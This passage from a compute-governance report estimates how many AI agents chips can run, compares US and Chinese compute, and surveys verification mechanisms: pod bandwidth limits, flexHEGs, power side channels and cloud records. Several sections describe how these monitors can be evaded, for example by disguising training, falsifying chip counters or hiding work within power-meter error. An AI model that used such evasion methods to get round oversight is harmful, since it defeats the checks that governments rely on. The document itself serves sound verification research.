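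Agents are also easier to divide among data centres than training is, because separate agents don't need to communicate, while training one model across several sites requires fast links between them. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up data centres only if they are linked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that rented just under 12 million TPP in each of ten unconnected data centres might therefore run ten times as many agents as it could in one, without needing a licence. The Bureau could close this gap by adding up the computing power each customer uses across all data centres, but it would then need to know every data centre's customers.

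### Forecasts of agent numbers

The best-known forecast of an agent population is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer at about 30 times human speed in March 2027. The supporting forecast measures computing power in H100-equivalents, a measure of FLOP/s.

If human speed is 10 tokens per second, each copy, running 30 times faster, generates 300 tokens per second. If the programmer had the same hardware requirements as DeepSeek-V3, with the same 100,000-token contexts, the formulas imply that 200,000 copies would need at least 230,000 GB300s at that speed. At 28 tokens per second, they would need only 7,000 GB300s. A roughly tenfold increase in speed therefore requires about 33 times as many chips.

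Fast agents need even more hardware in practice. An article in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test of GLM-5, an open model, on eight B200s serving a single user. At 8-bit precision the chips must read 42 GB per token, so their combined memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. Specialised software called TileRT reached 494, and ordinary serving software reached 136 at the same precision. Most of the loss comes from the delay in starting and coordinating many small operations. Bandwidth may double with each generation of chips, but SemiAnalysis reports that memory latency has not improved. A forecast of very fast agents based on bandwidth alone could therefore be too high by a factor of about three with the best software and about ten with ordinary software.

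SemiAnalysis also measured how serving each user faster reduces the number of users a chip can serve. In one set-up, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so each chip served about 1/300 as many users.

### Forecasts of national computing power

Most published forecasts estimate a stock of chips, usually in H100-equivalents, but don't convert it into a number of agents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips and divides each one's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, a method it says follows Epoch AI. The calculation doesn't include memory.

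A companion article, ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, works in the opposite direction, from use to chips. It estimates that China's AI services and training runs would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that chips reach 55% utilisation in inference and 80% in training. The estimate rises to 2.8 million if the whole fleet is only 20% utilised, which allows for chips that are idle, in transit or not yet installed. This one assumption changes the estimate fivefold, as much as most choices of hardware measure would.

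Comparisons between the United States and China differ even more because they count different things.

- Epoch AI compares what two companies make. It expects NVIDIA to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.
- The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates what each country would acquire in a year. With no US exports to China and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China. Approving the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip, would cut the ratio to less than four.
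- Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12.

Rhodium's approach is the most relevant to deployment because a rented chip runs agents as well as an owned one. Under strict enforcement, its ratio for 2030 still ranges from 5 to 17, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. None of these ratios compares numbers of agents, since a country might run more agents on the same chips by devoting a larger share of them to inference or accepting slower agents.

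### Horinger and Colossus 2 in bandwidth

Comparing two data centres shows how much the choice of measure matters. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity from cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips it probably contains. They estimate that it has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

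Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), citing a company filing, lists 110,000 GB200 chips and at least 330,000 GB300s at the Colossus 2 data center. Each chip has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.2 TB/s for Huawei's 910C. Multiplying the number of chips by the bandwidth of each gives total memory bandwidth.

| Measure | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1.3 billion | 24 billion | 5% |
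| H100-equivalents (8-bit speed) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| Memory bandwidth | 349 PB/s | 3,520 PB/s | 10% |
| Memory capacity | 14 PB | 116 PB | 12% |

Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 when measured by bandwidth, but still far behind. The uncertainty about Horinger's capacity is larger than the effect of changing the measure. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3–13% of Colossus 2.

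The measures may diverge further. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a new building opens with Ascend 950DT chips. These have about two-thirds of the 910C's processing speed by Epoch's measure but 25% more bandwidth. Horinger would then have 8% of the processing speed and about 13% of the bandwidth of Colossus 2 at the size Epoch projects for early 2027, if Colossus 2 keeps adding chips like its present ones.

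Horinger has about 100 times the 12 million TPP limit, and Colossus 2 has 2,000 times. At the benchmark's rate of 57.5 agents per chip, the GB300s at Colossus 2 could run 19 million coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro if the site did nothing else and its operators matched NVIDIA's tuning. That is nearly a hundred times the agent population in *AI 2027*, mainly because the benchmark's agents are much slower.

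### Memory supply as a forecasting variable

Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's production starts with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because HBM is scarcer than processors in China in 2026. Forecasters often start from the number of processors that factories can make, which would give the wrong answer in this case. Epoch takes the number of silicon wafers that Chinese memory makers devote to HBM, allows for defects and for the share that goes to Huawei's competitors, and divides the usable memory by the amount each chip needs. It then multiplies the number of chips by their processing speed.

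CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and Epoch's model projects 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. The next table shows the resulting gap if Huawei relies entirely on Chinese HBM.

| NVIDIA's output as a multiple of Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | about 200 | about 100 |
| Memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |
| Memory capacity (usable HBM) | 73 | 11 |

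The three measures would give very different estimates for 2028. Huawei would make 1% as much as NVIDIA measured by processing speed, but 9% measured by memory capacity. The memory figure is the better indicator of risk for a government worried about many slow agents with long contexts, while the processing speed figure is better if the concern is bulk reading of intercepted messages.

Huawei's output in 2026 is much larger than the table implies because the company has other sources of memory. Epoch estimates 1.5 million chips, of which only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 are 950PRs, which use cheaper, slower memory.

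A count of FLOP/s misses differences in memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, so both count as about half an H100. But the 950PR's memory moves 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT's moves 4 TB/s, so a single agent could write 2.5 times as fast on the 950DT. Epoch infers that Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill to save scarce HBM for decode. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's total output of 1.5 million chips would be about 5% of NVIDIA's in 2026, compared with just under 4% by processing speed.

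Price is another reason to look at memory bandwidth. At Epoch's assumed prices of $40,000 for NVIDIA's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing speed per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese operator who mainly needs decode may therefore be at much less of a disadvantage than the usual comparison of processing speed suggests, although Huawei's software is less mature and probably wastes more of the hardware's capacity.

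Because HBM is scarce, exporting chips can also reduce American supply. According to the Institute for Progress, if memory makers can't expand production, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both use the same kind of HBM. It calculates that the delayed B200s would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the exported H200s. They would have only 1.25 times the memory bandwidth (600 PB/s versus 480 PB/s) and about the same memory capacity. An argument about H200 exports that relies on the 1.7 figure therefore applies more to training and bulk output than to running agents.

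### Why these forecasts age quickly

Software changes can make a conversion obsolete within months. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. A forecast based on the slower program would have been too low by a factor of almost five. Rankings between chips can also change. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B200 were closely matched on DeepSeek V4 Pro until their order changed within a week in August 2026.

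New model designs change how many agents fit in a given amount of memory. In Kimi K3, roughly three of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the context. In principle, long-context agents could then need about a quarter as much memory. SemiAnalysis cautions that the saving is smaller in practice, because a serving system must store extra copies of the summary to reuse earlier text, for example one every 32,000 tokens.

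Other recent models use sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the cache for each token. This reduces the bandwidth an agent needs but not necessarily the memory. The DeepSeek-V3 estimates above are already dated in this respect. If sparse attention spreads, forecasts that convert bandwidth into numbers of agents will become outdated sooner than forecasts based on memory capacity.

Cheaper tokens let the same budget or the same chips support more work. As noted earlier, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Some of that decline comes from smaller models that match older large ones, so each chip can run more agents. Some comes from models that need fewer tokens to finish a task, which makes each agent more productive without changing the number of agents. A correct forecast of a million agents in 2028 could therefore still badly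 understate what they can do. Reporting tokens per day for a named model avoids part of this problem, because later readers can substitute a better model.

Shortages have the opposite effect, and they can change the chips themselves. NVIDIA originally planned to give its Rubin Ultra chip 1 TB of memory. Epoch reports that the company is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce, and that the denser racks for the chip have been delayed to 2028. Multiplying expected sales by 1 TB would therefore overestimate memory capacity by up to fivefold. The error in processing speed would be much smaller, since Epoch still expects the chip to be at least as fast as Rubin.

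Where electricity is the limit, the useful measure is agents per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Horinger about 480, so Colossus 2 is 2.5 times as efficient by processing speed, but only 1.8 times by bandwidth. Replacing old chips can matter more than finding new power. The GB300 supports 24 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, so a site that changed its chips could run many times more agents on the same power supply.

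Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, measured in H100-equivalents. At that rate, an estimate of how many agents the largest site can run would be too low by a factor of more than three after a year, even without improvements in software or models.

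## Feasibility studies of monitoring deployed compute

An inspector who can enter a data centre and identify its chips can determine all four hardware measures, because a chip's model determines its speed, memory and links. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as ready for use now. For chips in a known building, ease of measurement is therefore a weak reason to prefer one measure over another.

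The measures differ more in how easy they are to limit after installation. Links between servers run through cables and switches that inspectors can see and replace. Processing speed and memory bandwidth depend on settings inside the chip, which its owner controls, and changing the memory capacity means replacing the chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, nevertheless provides for limits on chips' FLOP/s or memory bandwidth, as well as on their links, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. By the decode formula, a cap on FLOP/s would make each chip resemble an H20 and hardly slow a few agents, while a cap on memory bandwidth would slow the inference that the treaty is meant to permit.

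### Limiting the links between groups of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes in some detail a limit on the bandwidth of links between chips. Operators would divide a data centre into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips. Links within a pod would still run at 400 gigabits per second or more, but the connection between a pod and the outside would carry only 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. Inspectors could check the equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing the operator's code, data or model.

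The proposal relies on training requiring far more traffic between pods than inference does. In a large training run, each pod typically holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every batch, the pods have to combine their gradients, the corrections that training makes to each weight. For Llama 3.1 405B, the gradients come to about 810 GB and a batch took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. During inference, pods work on separate requests, and only text has to enter or leave a pod. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod running the same model would read 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

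Newer training methods communicate much less because pods can train separately for a hundred steps before combining results, and can compress what they send about a hundredfold. If both savings apply in full, which is uncertain, training needs only 13.1 MB/s. A limit of 125 KB/s would still make training roughly 100 times slower, but the 1 GB/s limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023 for groups of up to 256 chips is 76 times the bandwidth needed.

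The limit hardly affects agents. If an agent's cache stays in the pod, only new text has to cross the boundary, which is about 2.3 KB for a typical call in the developers' coding sessions. The limit also applies to each pod separately, so an operator with a thousand pods can run a thousand times as many agents as an operator with one.

The slow connection between pods would cause some inconvenience. The cache of a 100,000-token agent on DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 7 GB and would need 16 hours to move to another pod. Sending the agent's text instead would take two seconds, but the new pod would have to prefill all of it. The connection might be too slow for images and video. Loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that allows fast transfers perhaps once every 48 hours.

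The limit of 1 megabit per second is only an illustration, and it already looks too low. DeepSeek's service in February 2025 handled about 500,000 input tokens per second for every 128 chips. Without compression, that is 1.06 MB/s, more than eight times the limit. A limit ten times higher would allow this traffic, but low-communication training would then be only about 10 times slower than normal, instead of 100 times slower.

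A model too large for one chip depends on the links inside a pod, so Scher and Thiergart point out that very small pods could restrict inference on large models. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on even eight H100s. Only this version of the proposal would limit deployment, and it would have to cap the total memory per pod rather than the number of chips. Four H100s hold 320 GB, while four Rubins hold 1,152 GB, enough for the whole model and some caches. Small pods would also make large models less efficient to serve, which is one reason GB300 racks support more agents per megawatt than single servers do.

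Scher and Thiergart think that limits built into networking equipment could be ready within two years, and limits built into chips in three to five. Ansari is less optimistic, rating the networking limits as near-term and the chip limits as speculative. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and further progress in this kind of training would weaken any fixed limit.

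### What other verification mechanisms would measure

Scher and Thiergart survey ways that countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement, mainly one against large training runs. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for use in domestic rules as well as treaties. The table combines their assessments of the mechanisms most relevant to deployed chips.

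| Mechanism | What it measures | Readiness | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, network layout | Available now | The provider cooperates |
| Power metering | Electricity use of a site | Available now for rough detection | Other heavy computing can be told apart |
| On-chip metering | Operations performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, 4 more to spread | Owners cannot alter the count |
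| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the declared work took place | 1–5 years | Both sides trust the data centre that repeats it |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Operations, data used, conditions of deployment | 2–5 years | Both sides trust the added hardware |

Most proposed on-chip meters count operations, which suits training. For coding agents, such a count would mostly record prefill, although decode usually takes longer. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for memory accesses and link traffic as well as operations. A meter that also reported memory accesses would track decode better. But NVIDIA designed these counters to find faults, and a determined owner might be able to change the readings.

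Re-running samples is part of a method called compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, the inspectors verify as much as they can, and both sides check whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. This works better for training than for agents, because a violation with agents can require far fewer chips. If inspectors could account for 99% of the time on 100,000 GB300s, the remaining 1% would equal 1,000 chips running continuously. That is few chips for a leading training run, but at the benchmark's rate of 57.5 agents per chip, they could support 57,500 coding agents.

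A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a second processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, and it can certify what the chip did or block work that breaks an agreed rule. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe the institutions they would need. Rival countries would have to agree on a design, supervise the factories, keep a registry of chips and deal with existing chips that lack the device.

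They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices in detail. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. That might deter somebody who needs thousands of compromised chips for training. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a few are enough to break rules on deployment, and that one might be enough to extract a powerful model. Security that is strong enough to enforce a limit on training could therefore fail to enforce a limit on small numbers of agents.

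### Recognising workloads from outside

Training leaves physical traces that inference does not, because after processing a batch the chip works backwards through the model to calculate the gradients and then updates the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of an H200 and found that the update was the most recognisable part of training, because power drops briefly while the chip waits on memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used nine of the chip's built-in measurements, read once a second, including power, memory activity, memory in use and traffic to the rest of the server.

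Thousands of chips in a data centre compute and then communicate in step, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, using a meter that takes only two readings a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the work that the operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different.

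| Study | Test conditions | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected for the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings on one H200, with 17 AI models | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected for the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200, with one very small model | At least 99.9% of training flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds |
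| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day for the hardest case |

These results are encouraging for detecting training, though none comes from a real large training run measured by an outside meter. Rahman and Tajdari tested the widest range of hardware and detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips at once. However, their method works only if the operator can't falsify the readings. An outside probe avoids this problem but needs physical access. Kimpson's method depends on a good recording of the declared work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during almost every idle period, and when the recording included training, the monitor could miss hidden training with no indication that it had failed.

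Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of inference power use against measurements. They warn that large offline batches, or servers used only for prefill, might have a power rhythm like that of training and set off false alarms. However, the most effective method they found for disguising training needed about 93% more computation to reach the same result.

All four studies test whether a chip is training, which limits their use for monitoring agents. A negative result does not show whether the chip is running one agent, a thousand agents or a recipe chatbot. In Kimpson's data, a monitor given only decode as its reference flagged all the prefill it was tested on, so electrical current can distinguish the two phases, at least when a small model does one at a time. If this held for real services, an inspector could estimate how a site divides its time between prefill and decode,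 and hence whether processing speed or memory bandwidth matters more there.

Finer distinctions have so far required measurements that greatly increase running time. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system distinguished families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, but its detailed measurements added 1,200–5,300% to the running time. Even identifying the model perfectly would not show what it was being used for. Scher and Thiergart expect the same model to look much the same whether it answers questions about sport or about cybersecurity.

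Power is also a poor measure of how much work a chip does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100s and calculated how much undeclared work could go undetected. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the values and the voltage, and a power meter cannot measure how much each contributes. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity at the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions. Ant Group's clusters had a similar problem without any deception, because at night their power use fell much less than the number of agent calls.

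Network traffic can add information. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic, and processor and memory activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody was trying to hide the training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered devices that copy random samples of the traffic itself. Tapping a chip's connection to its memory would be the most direct way to observe decode, but they judge it very difficult because terabytes pass through every second. Links between servers carry around 100 GB/s and are easier to tap, but they reveal less, and the operator may encrypt the traffic.

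### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference. Rollouts took about 95% of the running time in *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained agents on tasks of up to 30 steps. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they use up to 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and that memory bandwidth is the main limit on their speed. The share varies with the model, the task and the system's design, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

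Operators can generate rollouts and update weights on separate chips. A power monitor would probably classify the rollout chips' work as inference, because those chips never perform the weight updates that distinguish training. The chips that update the weights should still be recognisable, but there may be few of them.

Rollouts can also run more easily under a limit on links. Each pod returns text, which is small, but needs the new weights after an update. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that an update often leaves more than 99% of the weights unchanged, so the system can send only the changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports cutting the data sent per update from 14 GB to 140 MB, tested over the public internet.

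At 125 KB/s, sending 140 MB takes 19 minutes, compared with 31 hours for the full 14 GB. With the same hundredfold reduction in size, an update to a 405-billion-weight model would take 18 hours, or under two hours if the limit were ten times higher. The strict limit would therefore still hinder reinforcement learning on the largest models, but much less than it hinders conventional training.

This weakens any agreement that restricts training but not inference. It also makes memory bandwidth a better indicator of training capacity than it used to be, because a country with many H20s could generate rollouts on them and update the weights on a smaller number of faster chips.

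### Measuring use instead of specifications

A cloud provider's records show how customers used a chip, which can't be learned from the chip's specification. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, and companies that charge by the token also count tokens. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to govern inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial service. That count reflects only whether the technology exists, and Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs its own models.

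Chip-hours are easy to verify but a poor guide to the number of agents, because better serving software can raise the output of the same chips almost fivefold without changing the chip-hours billed. Token counts avoid this problem if they separate cached input, new input and output. Monitors would also need a count of simultaneous requests to distinguish a short burst by thousands of agents from a few agents working all day.

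Customer records provide information that hardware can't, and the aggregate TPP limit already depends on that information. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without inspecting the customer's data. Inference is harder to supervise this way than training because it arrives as a huge number of small, automated requests rather than a few long jobs. A customer can also spread work across several providers, none of which sees the total.

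Measured use is therefore the better guide to agents on commercial services, provided the companies share their records. For a stolen model on privately owned chips, or a government that refuses inspection, outsiders have no such records and must rely on the number of chips and their specifications. Forecasters could improve their estimates with the commercial records, for example by replacing an assumed number of agents per chip with a provider's measured number.

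### Privacy and cost

Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring inference raises stronger privacy objections than monitoring training, because the records concern what individuals ask. Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, and governments worry about foreign control of their computers.

Rahman and Tajdari reply that their measurements reveal no text, weights or training data. Totals of tokens and chip-hours reveal no text either, though they could expose how much business a company does. Because such data leave out content, they can show how many agents might be running but not whether they are doing harm. Scher and Thiergart suggest an automatic filter that reads requests and answers inside the data centre and reports only whether it found prohibited content. They estimate that it would add less than 10% to the cost of inference. The filter would also have to process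 every request, and people would still need a way to examine the ones it flagged.

The equipment varies widely in price and effort. Reading a chip's built-in counters does not measurably slow the chip, and one power meter can cover a whole site. Putting a sensor on every chip would require millions of sensors, and Scher and Thiergart think making them could take from several months to a couple of years. As an example, Aarne and Petrie put the cost of flexHEGs at 5% of the cost of a chip, or 10% if rival countries each insist on their own security hardware.

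Investigating false alarms may be the larger expense. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating, which is easier for a large training run, where the chips act together, than for agents that work independently.
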